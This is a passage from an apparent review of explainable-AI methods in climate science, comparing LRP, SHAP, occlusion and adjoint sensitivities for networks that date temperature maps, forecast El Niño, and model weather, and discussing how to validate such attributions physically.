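| LRP from the higher score | 3 | 1 |
| SHAP values of the probability of the predicted decade | 0 | 0.38 |

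The first and last rows each show a different region as the only relevant one, and both are correct for their targets. Region 2 alone determines the decade, but joint LRP assigns it no relevance.

LRP software often starts from the highest score instead. The relevance then concerns a single regime, but it still includes whatever that regime's score shares with the other scores. Either way, differences between the LRP and SHAP maps reflect both the method and the target.

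Clare and colleagues use the difference in targets to reconcile the two methods in one case. Near 60°N, SHAP values show that the wind raises the probability of regime A, while LRP shows it as evidence against that regime. They point out that the wind also raises the probabilities of regimes C and E there, so its net effect across all regimes may be unhelpful.

This argument needs a correction, because an input's SHAP values over all six regimes always add up to zero, so their total can't be negative. The six probabilities add up to 1 whatever the inputs are, so if the wind raises regimes A, C and E by a total of 0.3, it lowers B, D and F by 0.3. The argument depends instead on whether the wind raises a rival such as C more than it raises A, which an analyst can check by using both methods to explain the difference between the scores of A and C.

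Sonnewald and Lguensat had earlier explained their deterministic network with both LRP and LIME, which works by changing the inputs slightly. The maps were similar overall, but many of the negative values in the LRP maps were weak or missing in the LIME maps. With LRP, wind was the dominant positive input in every regime except A and F, the same two regimes where Clare and colleagues found a negative relevance for it. Negative LRP values therefore appear in both deterministic and Bayesian networks and tend to disappear with methods that change the inputs, so they probably come from how LRP was applied and not from the Bayesian weights.

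### Whether a small spread shows a robust network

The SHAP values vary little between sampled networks in all 42 cells, while the LRP values vary moderately or strongly in 19 of them. Clare and colleagues infer that the network is fairly robust, because its weights are more uncertain than its predictions. They interpret LRP as capturing the uncertainty of the model and SHAP values as capturing its effect on the output.

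Part of this is right. Sampled networks can have different weights and make the same predictions, and SHAP values depend only on the predictions. But three properties of the calculation would make the SHAP values vary less even if the network were not especially robust:

- **Saturation.** Clare and colleagues calculated SHAP values for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Suppose an input raises the difference between two regimes' scores from 0 to 4 in one sampled network and from 0 to 8 in another. The LRP value for the difference doubles. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982 in the first network and to 0.9997 in the second, so the SHAP value grows by less than 4%.
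- **Shared terms.** One sampled network might have the scores 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂, and another −3x₁ + x₂ and −3x₁ − x₂. Their probabilities and SHAP values are identical, but the LRP value of x₁ for the first score changes from 3 to −3 at x₁ = 1.
- **Near cancellation.** With an ε of 10⁻⁷, a unit whose contributions almost cancel in one sampled network can produce huge relevances there and ordinary ones in the next.

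A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same sampled networks and the same target, such as the difference between the scores of the two most probable regimes. If the SHAP values still varied much less, the remaining difference would come from the methods. Even then, a small spread would mean only that the sampled networks agree. The confident errors off South America show that they can agree on the wrong regime.

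In the published article, Clare and colleagues also tested the spread of LRP values on a second task. They trained a Bayesian network to predict the error of day-ahead temperature forecasts from the forecast itself, the height of the land, and a map of land and sea. They sorted the errors into classes so that they could apply LRP as they would to a classifier. The LRP values varied even more than in the ocean task. The forecast temperature mostly supported the prediction in one sampled network and mostly counted against it in another, so an analyst who explained only one of these networks could have drawn either conclusion.

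Clare and colleagues recommend combining a Bayesian network with one method that uses the network's internal weights, such as LRP, and one that uses only its outputs, such as SHAP values. *Southern Ocean Dynamics Under Climate Change* (2023) keeps both methods but replaces the Bayesian network with a set of separately trained networks, which predict the regimes in a more detailed climate model. Separately trained networks can differ more than samples from one Bayesian network, so comparing the spread of SHAP values between the two designs at the same Atlantic points would test robustness more strictly than comparing SHAP values with LRP.

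## What the maps have shown about the climate

Clare and colleagues had a theory of the ocean regimes before they had attribution maps, so the maps could only support or contradict it. Other scientists have used such maps to learn which regions reveal global warming, which parts of the ocean help forecast temperatures on land, and where climate models differ from the real world. Most of these maps pointed to known physics. A few led to new claims, some of which researchers checked with other evidence.

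### Dating temperature maps

Barnes and colleagues trained their dating network on 23 of 29 simulations and tested it on the other six. The simulations run from 1920 to 2099 and assume high future emissions. The network dated maps from before about 1960 poorly but became very accurate for later maps, as forced warming grew relative to internal swings. Barnes and colleagues trained the network 21 times, and each time the correlation between the predicted and actual years of observed maps was above 0.9.

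The LRP maps showed high relevance in the high-latitude North Atlantic during the 20th and early 21st centuries. The Southern Ocean and the northern Arabian Sea gained relevance during the 21st century. Barnes and colleagues attribute the Arabian Sea's gain to its small year-to-year variation, which makes even modest warming stand out. The Arctic, which warms fastest, had little relevance.

Climate scientists have a conventional measure for this, the signal-to-noise ratio. Barnes and colleagues calculated it for each climate model and grid point, then averaged it over the models:

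ratio = (mean of 1990–2009 − mean of 1920–1949) / standard deviation of the yearly values in 1920–1949

For example, the ratio of warming to standard deviation is 1.3 for a place in the Arctic that warmed by 2 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and 3 for a patch of tropical ocean that warmed by 0.6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The Arctic had a low ratio in the simulations, and the models also differed in how much it warms. Both the relevance map and the conventional map therefore show the Arctic as a poor indicator.

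The relevance and signal-to-noise maps differ over eastern China, where relevance was high between about 1970 and 2020 but the signal-to-noise ratio for temperature was near zero. Suppose global warming reaches 0, 1 and 2 °C in 1950, 2000 and 2050, while pollution keeps warming in eastern China at 0 °C until 2000 and the region then catches up by 2050. The gap between the two is 0, 1 and 0 °C, so a network can identify the year 2000 from the large gap. The signal-to-noise ratio misses this because it is calculated separately for each place. Barnes and colleagues attribute the contrast to aerosols, the small particles in polluted air.

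They also explained the network's predictions for two observed years. In 1997 a strong El Niño warmed the eastern tropical Pacific, and in 2015 much of the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics was unusually warm. Neither region had high relevance. In both years the most relevant regions were the Southern Ocean and the west coast of southern Africa, so the network apparently didn't use a year's largest anomalies to predict its date.

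A second network estimated the year of each map of annual rainfall, using simulations from 22 climate models. Its relevance maps were noisier because rainfall varies more from place to place. Antarctica and eastern China stood out in the 20th century. By the end of the 21st century, the most relevant regions were the Mediterranean and the western coasts of South America and southern Africa.

### Simulations with one forcing left out

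The aerosol explanation for eastern China was plausible, but the relevance maps could not confirm it. Labe and Barnes (2021) had simulations that could, described in *Detecting Climate Signals Using Explainable AI With Single-Forcing Large Ensembles*. They used three ensembles from the climate model CESM1, each with 20 runs covering 1920 to 2080. All forcings changed over time in the first ensemble, greenhouse gases stayed at their 1920 level in the second, and industrial aerosols stayed at their 1920 level in the third. For each ensemble, they trained dense networks with the same two layers of 20 units as before, then gave them observed temperature maps from 1920 to 2015.

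| Ensemble | Dating of observed maps | Relevance of Southeast Asia | Relevance of the North Atlantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forcings | Years in roughly the right order only after 1980 | High | Medium |
| Constant greenhouse gases | No skill | High | Lowest |
| Constant aerosols | Years in the right order, but about four decades off | Lower | Highest |

Labe and Barnes used a form of the alpha-beta rule that returns only positive contributions. To decide which relevance values to ignore, they shuffled the years and runs of the simulations, trained 500 networks on the shuffled data, and took the 95th percentile of the resulting relevance values as a threshold. The final maps show only values above it. About 5% of grid points (roughly 690 of the 13,824 on one map) would pass this threshold even if there were nothing to learn. Isolated points therefore mean little, but a broad region above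 the threshold is unlikely to be noise.

Southeast Asia and India were less relevant when aerosols stayed constant, which is consistent with the aerosol explanation. This is stronger evidence than a second attribution method could give, because Labe and Barnes changed the proposed cause in the simulated climate. The result also held across 100 networks per ensemble. However, relevance is relative, so the North Atlantic's increased relevance in the same networks could by itself have lowered the relevance of other regions. All the simulations also come from one climate model.

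The North Atlantic result is harder to interpret. Climate scientists had already described a patch there that has cooled or warmed little while the rest of the ocean warmed. The rule used to make the map also leaves out evidence against the predicted decade. This matters here because the z rule and DeepSHAP gave parts of the region opposite signs when Bommer and colleagues reused the task.

Surprisingly, the network trained on simulations with fixed aerosols ordered the observed years more accurately than the network trained with all forcings, even though both greenhouse gases and aerosols changed in the real world. One possible reason is that CESM1 responds to aerosols differently from the real climate. The relevance maps for the observed years don't show whether this is the cause, because they were similar for the two networks. The main difference was that the fixed-aerosol network had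 somewhat higher relevance in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean.

The dating task also works for smaller areas. *Changes in United States summer temperatures* applies it to seasonal maps of the contiguous United States, using several attribution methods. The human influence on average minimum temperatures was detectable by the early 2000s and appeared first in the east. Labe lists further uses, including studying a simulated climate intervention and recognizing future emission scenarios.

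### Global warming in a single day's rainfall

Rainfall on a single day varies so much from place to place that linear methods had failed to detect global warming in it. In *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a CNN to estimate a year's global mean temperature from a map of one day's rainfall. The CNN has five convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and a dense layer of 32 units. Each map shows departures from the usual rainfall for that calendar day on a 2.5-degree grid. The training data were 730,000 days from 80 runs of the climate model CESM2 between 1850 and 2100. Ham, Kim and colleagues averaged the estimates of five networks with different starting weights.

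Ham and colleagues then applied the CNN to real rainfall data from satellites, rain gauges and weather reanalyses, which combine observations with a forecast model. For 1980 to 2020, the yearly averages of its estimates correlated at 0.88 with the observed global temperature. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, reached only 0.33 to 0.36. Since the mid-2010s, the CNN's estimate has exceeded the range of natural variability on more than half of all days. In simulations of 1850 to 1950, such days made up more than 10.9% of the year in only 2.5% of years.

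To find what the CNN was responding to, the rainfall record was split into fluctuations of different lengths, and each part was passed to the CNN separately. Fluctuations shorter than 10 days produced most of the rise in estimated temperature. Longer ones contributed almost nothing, and the long-term trend in rainfall lowered the estimate in three of four datasets.

They located these fluctuations with occlusion, setting whole blocks of grid points to zero instead of the single points of the earlier benchmark:

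occlusion of block B = f(x) − f(x with all inputs in B set to zero)

Here the block is a square of 7 by 7 grid points, or 17.5 degrees on each side. It slides over the map, and each result is assigned to the point at the block's centre. Setting the block to zero replaces its values with the usual rainfall for that day of the year.

Occlusion doesn't divide the prediction into shares. In the earlier rainfall example, f = 2w + wh with a wind of w = 1 and a humidity of h = 3, the prediction is 5. Removing the wind lowers it by 5 and removing the humidity lowers it by 3, a total of 8. Each drop is what the input contributes when it is added last, whereas a SHAP value averages over all orders. With sliding blocks, most grid points also belong to 49 different blocks. Occlusion maps are therefore useful for comparing places, but adding up their values doesn't give a valid regional total.

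Ham and colleagues calculated the trend of the occlusion values at each point from 1980 to 2020 and found it strongly positive in the northern part of the tropical eastern Pacific, northern South America, the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. They repeated the analysis with smaller blocks and two other methods.

| Method | Baseline | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Usual rainfall for the day | Blocks of 7 by 7 points, then 5 by 5 |
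| SHAP values, estimated from gradients | 1,000 random training maps | – |
| Integrated gradients | Usual rainfall for the day | Six points along the path |

All three methods found the same hotspots. The agreement between integrated gradients and gradient-based SHAP is weak evidence, because the SHAP estimates are averages of integrated gradients. The agreement with occlusion is more convincing, since occlusion uses no gradients and only compares predictions. But all three methods explain the same five networks, so they can't show whether the rainfall itself has changed.

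In the hotspots, the occlusion values were highest for very wet and very dry days and lowest for ordinary ones, which gives a V-shaped curve. A model with this response gives a higher estimate for a period with bigger swings in both directions, even if average rainfall stays the same. For example, if the output is the size of the anomaly, |x|, anomalies of 2 and −2 both raise it by 2. In a linear model with the output 0.5x, the same anomalies contribute 1 and −1 and cancel, which explains why ridge regression missed the signal.

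Ham and colleagues then tested the claim without the network, by calculating the standard deviation of the rapid fluctuations directly from the rainfall data. In the hotspots, it rose by more than natural variability could explain and, in relative terms, about three times as fast as average rainfall. Most hotspots lie over oceans, where there are few direct measurements, but one extends over the eastern United States. Daily rain gauges there also recorded growing fluctuations, while gauges in the western United States, outside the hotspots, showed no organised pattern.

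Earlier climate projections had shown that rainfall becomes more variable with warming, partly because warmer air carries more moisture. Ham and colleagues found that the change is also visible in observations. The CNN still detected the change when they trained it on 20 other simulations from the latest generation of climate models, so the result does not depend on CESM2 alone.

### El Niño and the following season

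Attribution maps can also show where the information in a forecast comes from. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff introduced LRP to this field in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019), using two problems with known answers. They trained dense networks with two hidden layers of eight ReLU units.

Toms and colleagues trained their first network to recognise El Niño and La Niña, its cool counterpart, from monthly maps of sea surface temperature anomalies. They trained it on data from 1880 to 1990 and tested it on later months. The network classified all 654 training maps and all 168 test maps correctly. The average relevance map for 337 El Niño months highlighted the tropical Pacific. Individual relevance maps differed between the two types of El Niño, with high relevance in the eastern Pacific for an event in 1998 and in the central Pacific for one in 1987.

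Their LRP rules limit what these maps can show. In the upper layers they used only positive weights and biases. For the first layer they used the w² rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the temperatures. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer therefore spreads its relevance in a fixed pattern, and every relevance map is a mixture of these eight patterns. The input temperatures only determine how much of each pattern appears. The shift from the central to the eastern Pacific shows that the two types of El Niño activated the units in different proportions. It doesn't show that the highlighted points were unusually warm, because a point with an average temperature can receive just as much relevance.

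Toms and colleagues also compared the network with a regression method, which classified 81.5% of the samples correctly, and concluded that nonlinear effects matter for recognising El Niño. The comparison doesn't support this, because a linear function could classify almost every sample correctly. They had labelled the months by the average sea surface temperature anomaly in a box in the tropical Pacific, and the network's inputs included the temperatures in that box, so a linear function would only need to average them. Their regression did worse because it used a pattern covering the whole globe.

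The second network used sea surface temperatures north of 20°S to predict whether a place near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than usual over a 60-day period. For periods centred 60 days ahead, it was right 67% of the time. The relevance maps showed that the tropical Pacific was the main source of information for predictions several months ahead. The North Pacific became more important at shorter lead times and dominated when the network predicted temperatures for the same time as its inputs. The regression pattern still highlighted the tropical Pacific in that case.

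Earlier research had found that the North Pacific influences temperatures in western North America independently of the tropics, so the relevance maps showed a known result that the regression had missed. However, the network was only slightly more accurate than the regression. It was tested on roughly 7,000 daily samples, but each concerned a 60-day average, so together they cover only about 120 separate periods. With so few, a success rate of 67% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

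### Forecasts from weeks to years ahead

The same group then tried to forecast average land temperatures over the next five years. They used 1,200 years of a CESM2 simulation without human influence, in which all predictability comes from internal variability. They trained a separate network with 32 hidden units for each point on a 5-degree grid. The inputs were four maps of sea surface temperature, from the current month and from 3, 6 and 9 months earlier, each averaged over the preceding two years.

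LRP traced the forecasts for different parts of North America to different parts of the ocean:

- For Central America, the most relevant waters were off the east coast of Japan.
- For the west coast, they were in the north-central Pacific.
- For the centre of the continent, they were in the tropical Pacific.
- For the northeast, the North Atlantic was especially important.

When the group sorted the relevance maps for a place on the west coast into three clusters, one highlighted the waters off Japan, one the North Atlantic and one the North Pacific. Averaging the maps would have hidden these differences and suggested a single pattern spanning all three regions. The regions resemble those of known slow ocean oscillations, but the researchers said that only a study of the mechanisms could establish the link. The training data were also limited, since 900 years contain only 180 separate five-year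 periods.

Mayer and Barnes (2021), in *Subseasonal Forecasts of Opportunity Identified by an Explainable Neural Network*, trained a network on tropical data and used its confidence to find conditions in which North Atlantic weather is more predictable than usual weeks ahead. One source of such conditions is the Madden-Julian oscillation, a region of heavy rain that moves eastward through the tropics over one to two months and affects weather far away.

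LRP highlighted tropical regions that scientists already knew to influence the weather at higher latitudes. Mayer and Barnes also found a possible new pattern, which Mayer still labels with a question mark in a later presentation that cites work from 2025. *Assessing decadal variability of subseasonal forecasts of opportunity using explainable AI* reports that, in CESM2 simulations, the predictability that comes from the tropics changes from decade to decade, so a pattern that helps in one period may be less useful in another.

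*Predicting slowdowns in decadal climate warming trends with explainable neural networks* uses a neural network and maps of the heat stored in the ocean to predict whether global warming will temporarily slow down. The attribution maps highlighted areas away from the equator, in patterns resembling phase changes of the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation. Scientists had already linked this slow alternation between warmer and cooler states of the Pacific to such slowdowns.

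Researchers trained networks on CESM2 simulations to forecast heavy summer rain in the US Midwest up to 56 days ahead from the saltiness of the North Atlantic. Evaporation leaves salt behind, so saltier water can be a sign that moisture has entered the air. The attribution maps highlighted the Caribbean Sea and the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then tracked moisture through a reanalysis and found that water evaporating from these regions falls as rain in the Midwest. This supports a physical link between the salinity and the rain, but doesn't measure how much the link improves real forecasts.

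### Differences between climate models and observations

Networks trained on climate simulations can reveal errors in those simulations when given observations. Barnes and colleagues subtracted the global mean from every temperature map, so their network had to rely on regional differences. It still dated simulated maps from after 2000 to within five years, but its dates for observed maps were about 30 years too late. For example, it estimated that the observed map for 1985 was from 2016.

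LRP can show which regions led to the date 2016, but it can't show what would have led to 1985. Barnes and colleagues therefore used backward optimisation, which keeps the network fixed and changes the input:

1. Give the network the observed map and compare its answer with the correct year.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how a small change at each grid point would reduce the error.
3. Change the map slightly in that direction.
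4. Repeat until the predicted year is correct and stays correct.

Altering the 1985 map took 189 steps. The original and altered maps looked almost the same, but the continents and the North Pacific had become slightly cooler and most other oceans slightly warmer. Barnes and colleagues concluded that the simulations were too cold over land relative to the oceans in the 1980s. The real contrast between land and sea in 1985 resembled the one that the simulations produce decades later.

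The method is better at finding the contrast between land and ocean temperatures than at showing which of the two is wrong. If a network dates maps by land temperature minus ocean temperature, the calculation cools the land and warms the ocean by equal amounts, even if the simulated oceans are correct. It can also miss errors in regions that don't affect the network's output, because it leaves those regions unchanged. Scientists can check the contrast directly by comparing simulations with observations, without a network.

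When Barnes and colleagues trained networks on rainfall maps that included the global mean, most of the networks put the observed years closer to reverse order than to chronological order. The networks had learned to rely on the global mean, but the observed value differed systematically from that of every simulation. Removing the global mean from the maps improved the order. Barnes and colleagues found the error by comparing networks trained on the two versions of the data. An attribution map would probably not have exposed it, because a network that uses the global mean spreads its dependence over all 4,050 grid points and no region stands out.

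### Known physics and new claims

The studies above contain nine main findings from attribution maps.

| Finding | Known before? | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China helps to date maps from around 2000 | The cooling by aerosols was known, but not its use for dating | Simulations with constant aerosols |
| Daily rainfall in some regions has become more variable | Predicted by climate models, but not found in observations | Rainfall data and rain gauges |
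| Salinity in the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico helps to forecast Midwest rain weeks ahead | New at this time scale | Moisture tracking |
| A new pattern helps to forecast North Atlantic weather weeks ahead | New | None so far |
| Tropical hotspots affect North Atlantic weather | Yes | Not needed |
| El Niño occurs in eastern and central types | Yes | Not needed |
| The tropical and North Pacific affect temperatures in western North America | Yes | Not needed |
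| Several ocean regions help to predict North American temperatures over five years | The regions were known, but not their role in the simulation | None so far |
| Pacific heat patterns precede slowdowns in warming | Yes | Not needed |

In five of the nine cases, the maps mainly showed known physics or known regions. In three, they led to an at least partly new claim that researchers then checked with other evidence. In the remaining case, they showed a new pattern that has not been checked. The sample is small and not random, so these proportions are only a rough guide. Bommer and colleagues mention another study that confirmed existing knowledge, by Gibson and colleagues, whose networks forecast seasonal rainfall from processes that scientists already considered relevant.

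The high share of confirmations is partly deliberate. Toms and colleagues chose problems with known answers to find out whether the methods could be trusted. Studies whose maps make no physical sense may also be less likely to be published, which would make the methods look more reliable than they are.

Recent work has not changed this balance much. Hunt and Harrison's 2025 monsoon maps also highlighted a known wind system. Hui and colleagues went further in 2026 by testing their El Niño patterns on the climate model itself.

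## Checking an explanation before drawing a physical conclusion

Suppose the attribution map for an El Niño forecast highlights high sea level in the equatorial Pacific. A scientist would need separate evidence to conclude that the network used sea level, that high sea level actually precedes El Niño, and that it helps to cause El Niño.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
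| The map describes the network | The network's output changes as the map implies when the highlighted inputs change | The method adds noise, drops signs or depends on an unsuitable baseline |
| The network has learned a real relation | The relation also holds in observations or in a physical model that played no part in training | The relation exists only in the training data |
| The relation is causal | The outcome changes when someone changes the highlighted quantity itself | Another quantity drives both |

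An attribution can be correct, and the relation the network uses can be real, even when the input does not cause the predicted outcome. For example, let d be the depth of the thermocline. A deeper thermocline means more warm water, which expands and raises the sea level s. Suppose that s = d in standardised units and that the warming ten months later is T = 2d. A network that computes f = 2s forecasts T perfectly. For s = 1, the attribution to sea level is 2, which is correct, and the relation between sea level and later warming is real. But raising the sea level without deepening the thermocline would not change T.

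A plausible map proves none of the three claims. Suppose 90% of maps would look plausible if the network had learned a real relation, and 60% if it had not. Seeing a plausible map would then multiply the odds that the network learned a real relation by only 1.5. The 60% is invented, but the true figure may well be high, because the climate links so many distant regions that a specialist can find a mechanism for most highlighted areas. Higgs and colleagues note that most attribution studies still rely on expert judgement to separate physical signals from artefacts of the method.

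### Testing the map on the network

A sensitivity map makes a prediction that anyone with access to the network can check. If the inputs change by small amounts δᵢ, the output should change by

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For example, if the gradient is 0.5 °C per standard deviation at each of two grid points, raising both by 0.2 standard deviations should raise the forecast by 0.2 °C. If the forecast rises by only 0.05 °C, the gradient map does not describe how the network responds to changes of that size.

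Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, ran this test on CTEFNet, a convolutional-transformer network that forecasts El Niño from 12 months of ocean and atmosphere maps. They averaged its gradients over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. They then changed the sea surface temperature and wind stress in three tropical regions, following the anomaly patterns observed in each event. The forecast changed by almost the amount predicted from the gradients. Using observed patterns also kept the altered maps more realistic than changing single points would have.

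This test needs only the network, so it can't show whether the ocean would respond in the same way.

### Comparing the network with an adjoint

A physical model can supply the missing reference. Suppose a weather model turns an initial state x₀ into a forecast. Its tangent-linear model is a matrix M that converts a small change in x₀ into the resulting change in the forecast. The transpose of M is the adjoint, which carries the gradient of a forecast quantity J back to the initial state:

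∂J/∂x₀ = Mᵀ · ∂J/∂x_forecast

Backpropagation does the same calculation for a network, so the two gradients can be compared directly if both models forecast the same quantity from the same state.

In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network with a physical model for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in 2010. They used SFNO, a network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, to calculate how the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead depended on the initial state. An earlier study had calculated the same sensitivities with the adjoint of the physical model.

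The two sets of maps looked very similar. Both linked the storm's strength to a narrow filament of moisture west of Portugal and showed the same S-shaped pattern in the north-south wind. When Baño-Medina and colleagues added a small gradient-based disturbance to the initial state, the predicted wind energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in places, and when they subtracted it, the energy fell by up to the same amount. Moving the disturbance 20 degrees west, into an area of low sensitivity, made little or no difference to the forecast.

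Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison purely qualitative, because SFNO and the physical model had different grids, variables and starting data. It also covers only one storm in detail. SFNO's maps contained a signal high in the atmosphere for which they know no physical reason, and its surface pressure responded less than the physical model's. So the agreement is good evidence that SFNO learned the main moisture and wind relations for this storm, but not that all its sensitivities are right.

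Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got a less favourable result for GraphCast, another global weather network. They first checked numerically that the gradients correctly described the network, and two calculations that should give the same number agreed to 15 digits. They then changed the east-west wind at one point in the jet stream and compared the response after six hours with that of MPAS-A, a physical model.

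Both models produced a disturbance downstream, as expected from large-scale atmospheric waves. But GraphCast also kept a strong response at the point of the original change, although the wind should have carried it away. Running the calculation backwards from a temperature forecast gave a similar result. GraphCast's forecast depended on the earlier temperature only at the same spot, while MPAS-A's depended on temperatures upstream. GraphCast's sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong as MPAS-A's.

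The humidity result is the weakest of these, because the adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out clouds, rain and radiation. Some of GraphCast's extra sensitivity could therefore come from real processes that the adjoint lacks. Missing clouds are unlikely, however, to explain a disturbance that stays in place in a jet stream.

The findings on SFNO and GraphCast concern different networks, weather situations and lead times, so they do not contradict each other. Matching the models more closely would make such comparisons easier to interpret. For example, *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) uses MPAS with a horizontal resolution and upper boundary as close as possible to GraphCast's.

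### Good forecasts with wrong sensitivities

Chen and colleagues removed the mismatch altogether. They simulated convection in a thin layer of fluid heated from below, trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, and compared their gradients with the exact adjoint of the simulation on 20 others. The forecast quantity was the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. They measured the error of a network's sensitivity g against the adjoint's g_adj as

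error = ‖g − g_adj‖ / ‖g_adj‖

They also calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Sensitivity error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB (attention) | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer (attention) | 2 | almost 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO (Fourier transforms) | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
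| FNO (Fourier transforms) | 4 | almost 2 | about 0.3 |

A map with a sensitivity of zero everywhere would have an error of exactly 1. Three of the four networks had larger sensitivity errors than this, although the average forecast error of every network stayed below about 12% even after 100 steps. The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the worst forecaster.

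When Chen and colleagues disturbed the initial state, each network responded much as its gradients predicted, so the maps described the networks correctly. The errors came from three networks that had learned the wrong responses. This result agrees with the earlier finding for the Lorenz-63 system. Training rewards correct forecasts and only indirectly constrains how a network responds to small changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that some architectures preserve local responses better, but they caution that differences in size or training could also explain the ranking.

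A model can respond realistically for the wrong reason. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested whether tiny disturbances grow rapidly in AI weather models, as they do in the atmosphere. The disturbances did not grow rapidly in one group of models, and in another they did so only because of numerical noise. A scientist who looked only at the growth would have wrongly concluded that the second group represents the physics behind it.

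Most climate networks have no matched adjoint, so Chen and colleagues relied on indirect evidence for CTEFNet. Besides the test on the network itself, they checked that the average sensitivity map held up when they left out each of the strongest El Niño events in turn, and they compared the map with known physics. For example, the network predicted a stronger El Niño when the tropical North Atlantic was cooler, a link that earlier research had described. They call this consistency with established dynamics rather than validation. A network with a stable but wrong response would also pass the test of leaving out single events.

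Improved forecasts are ambiguous evidence too. Higgs and colleagues report that Vonich and Hakim used gradients through GraphCast to adjust its initial states and cut the error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. The adjustments may have corrected errors in the initial states, or they may have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself. A scientist could test this by starting a physical model from the adjusted states.

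### Steering a physical model

Testing a causal claim requires changing the supposed cause. Labe and Barnes did this for aerosols with simulations that left out one forcing. Hui and colleagues did it for El Niño by pushing the Zebiak–Cane model towards the AGOP patterns that explain a CNN that forecasts ten months ahead. They used the patterns for an extreme El Niño of 4.45 °C and a strong La Niña of −2.14 °C.

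They couldn't simply add a pattern to the model, because the network sees 2,160 values on a map and the model's state has 28,591 values of different kinds. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Measure how much of the pattern e a state x contains, as the product q = e · x.
2. Choose a target value for q.
3. Make nine small changes to the model's state during three months so that q reaches the target. Of all the possible changes, choose those that look most like the model's usual variations.
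4. Let the model run freely for ten months and record the temperature in the eastern Pacific.

One experiment started from the two extreme events and reduced the pattern in steps. Both events weakened and eventually reversed. Increasing the pattern by up to 30% hardly strengthened them.

In the other experiment, they took ten ordinary states and raised the pattern to the level of the extreme event.

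| Target | Extreme event | Result after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | 4.45 °C | 4.33 to 4.59 °C in nine runs, 3.16 °C in one |
| La Niña | −2.14 °C | −1.86 to −1.46 °C in nine runs; in one the calculation of the changes failed |

Hui and colleagues repeated the second experiment with other directions. AGOP produced the most warming on average. For La Niña, the gradient and the average of the strongest 10% of events cooled the Pacific about as much as AGOP. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP gave less consistent results, but they may still be correct as attributions. They estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, which can differ from the direction in which to change that input, as the example f = x₁ − x₂ showed earlier.

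The experiment is much stronger evidence than a plausible map, since the patterns changed the behaviour of a model that had only supplied data to the CNN. But the average of past strong events also pushed the model in the intended direction every time, and it can be calculated without a neural network. The explanation therefore added only the extra warming in the El Niño runs, and the evidence for that comes from one CNN and one extreme event.

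Step 3 also limits the causal conclusion. In the sea level example, high sea level always occurs with a deep thermocline in the model's usual variations. Steering towards high sea level would therefore also deepen the thermocline, and the Pacific would warm even though sea level itself has no effect. The experiment shows that a state containing the whole pattern leads to El Niño, but not that every highlighted part contributes.

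Besides a deep thermocline along the equator, which theory predicts, the El Niño pattern has a shallow thermocline in the southeastern Pacific. Both features appear before nearly all of the strongest events in the simulation. Hui and colleagues treat the southeastern feature's role as a hypothesis that may apply only to the Zebiak–Cane model. Changing thermocline depth in each region while holding the other fixed would show whether each has its own effect. Repeating the experiment in a more complete climate model would show whether the result extends beyond this simplified one.

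### Retraining on the selected inputs

An easier test, for the many scientists who have no physical model they can steer, is to train a new network on only the inputs that the explanation marked as important. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Untangling the contribution of input parameters to an artificial intelligence PM2.5 forecast*, did this for a network that forecasts PM2.5, fine particles that pollute the air. The inputs described the weather, emissions and land use at several times. LRP assigned about 80% of the relevance to a small part of the variables and time steps. According to a summary by Higgs and colleagues, a network trained on this part alone had no significant loss of forecast skill.

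The retraining test shows that the selected inputs are sufficient for the forecast, but not that they are necessary, because another selection might work just as well. In the sea level example, a network trained on sea level alone keeps its full skill, and so does one trained on thermocline depth alone. If LRP gives all the relevance to sea level, that selection passes the test even though it leaves out thermocline depth, which is the cause.

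The test would be more informative with two more training runs, one using only the discarded inputs and one using a random selection of the same size as the original. If either network performs as well as the one trained on the selected inputs, the test reveals little about which inputs contain the information. If both do clearly worse, the selected inputs contain information that the others don't. Even then, the selected inputs might only be correlated with the cause.

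### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain neural networks. An explanation that matched a network for every input would be equivalent to the network, so a simpler explanation must leave something out or be wrong for some inputs.

Even exact SHAP values for a prediction don't determine which function the model computes. In the earlier rainfall example, f = 2w + wh predicts 5 for a wind of 1 and a humidity of 3, with SHAP values of 3.5 and 1.5. The function 3.5w + 0.5h gives the same prediction and the same SHAP values. But if the wind doubles and the humidity stays the same, the first function predicts 10 and the second 8.5.

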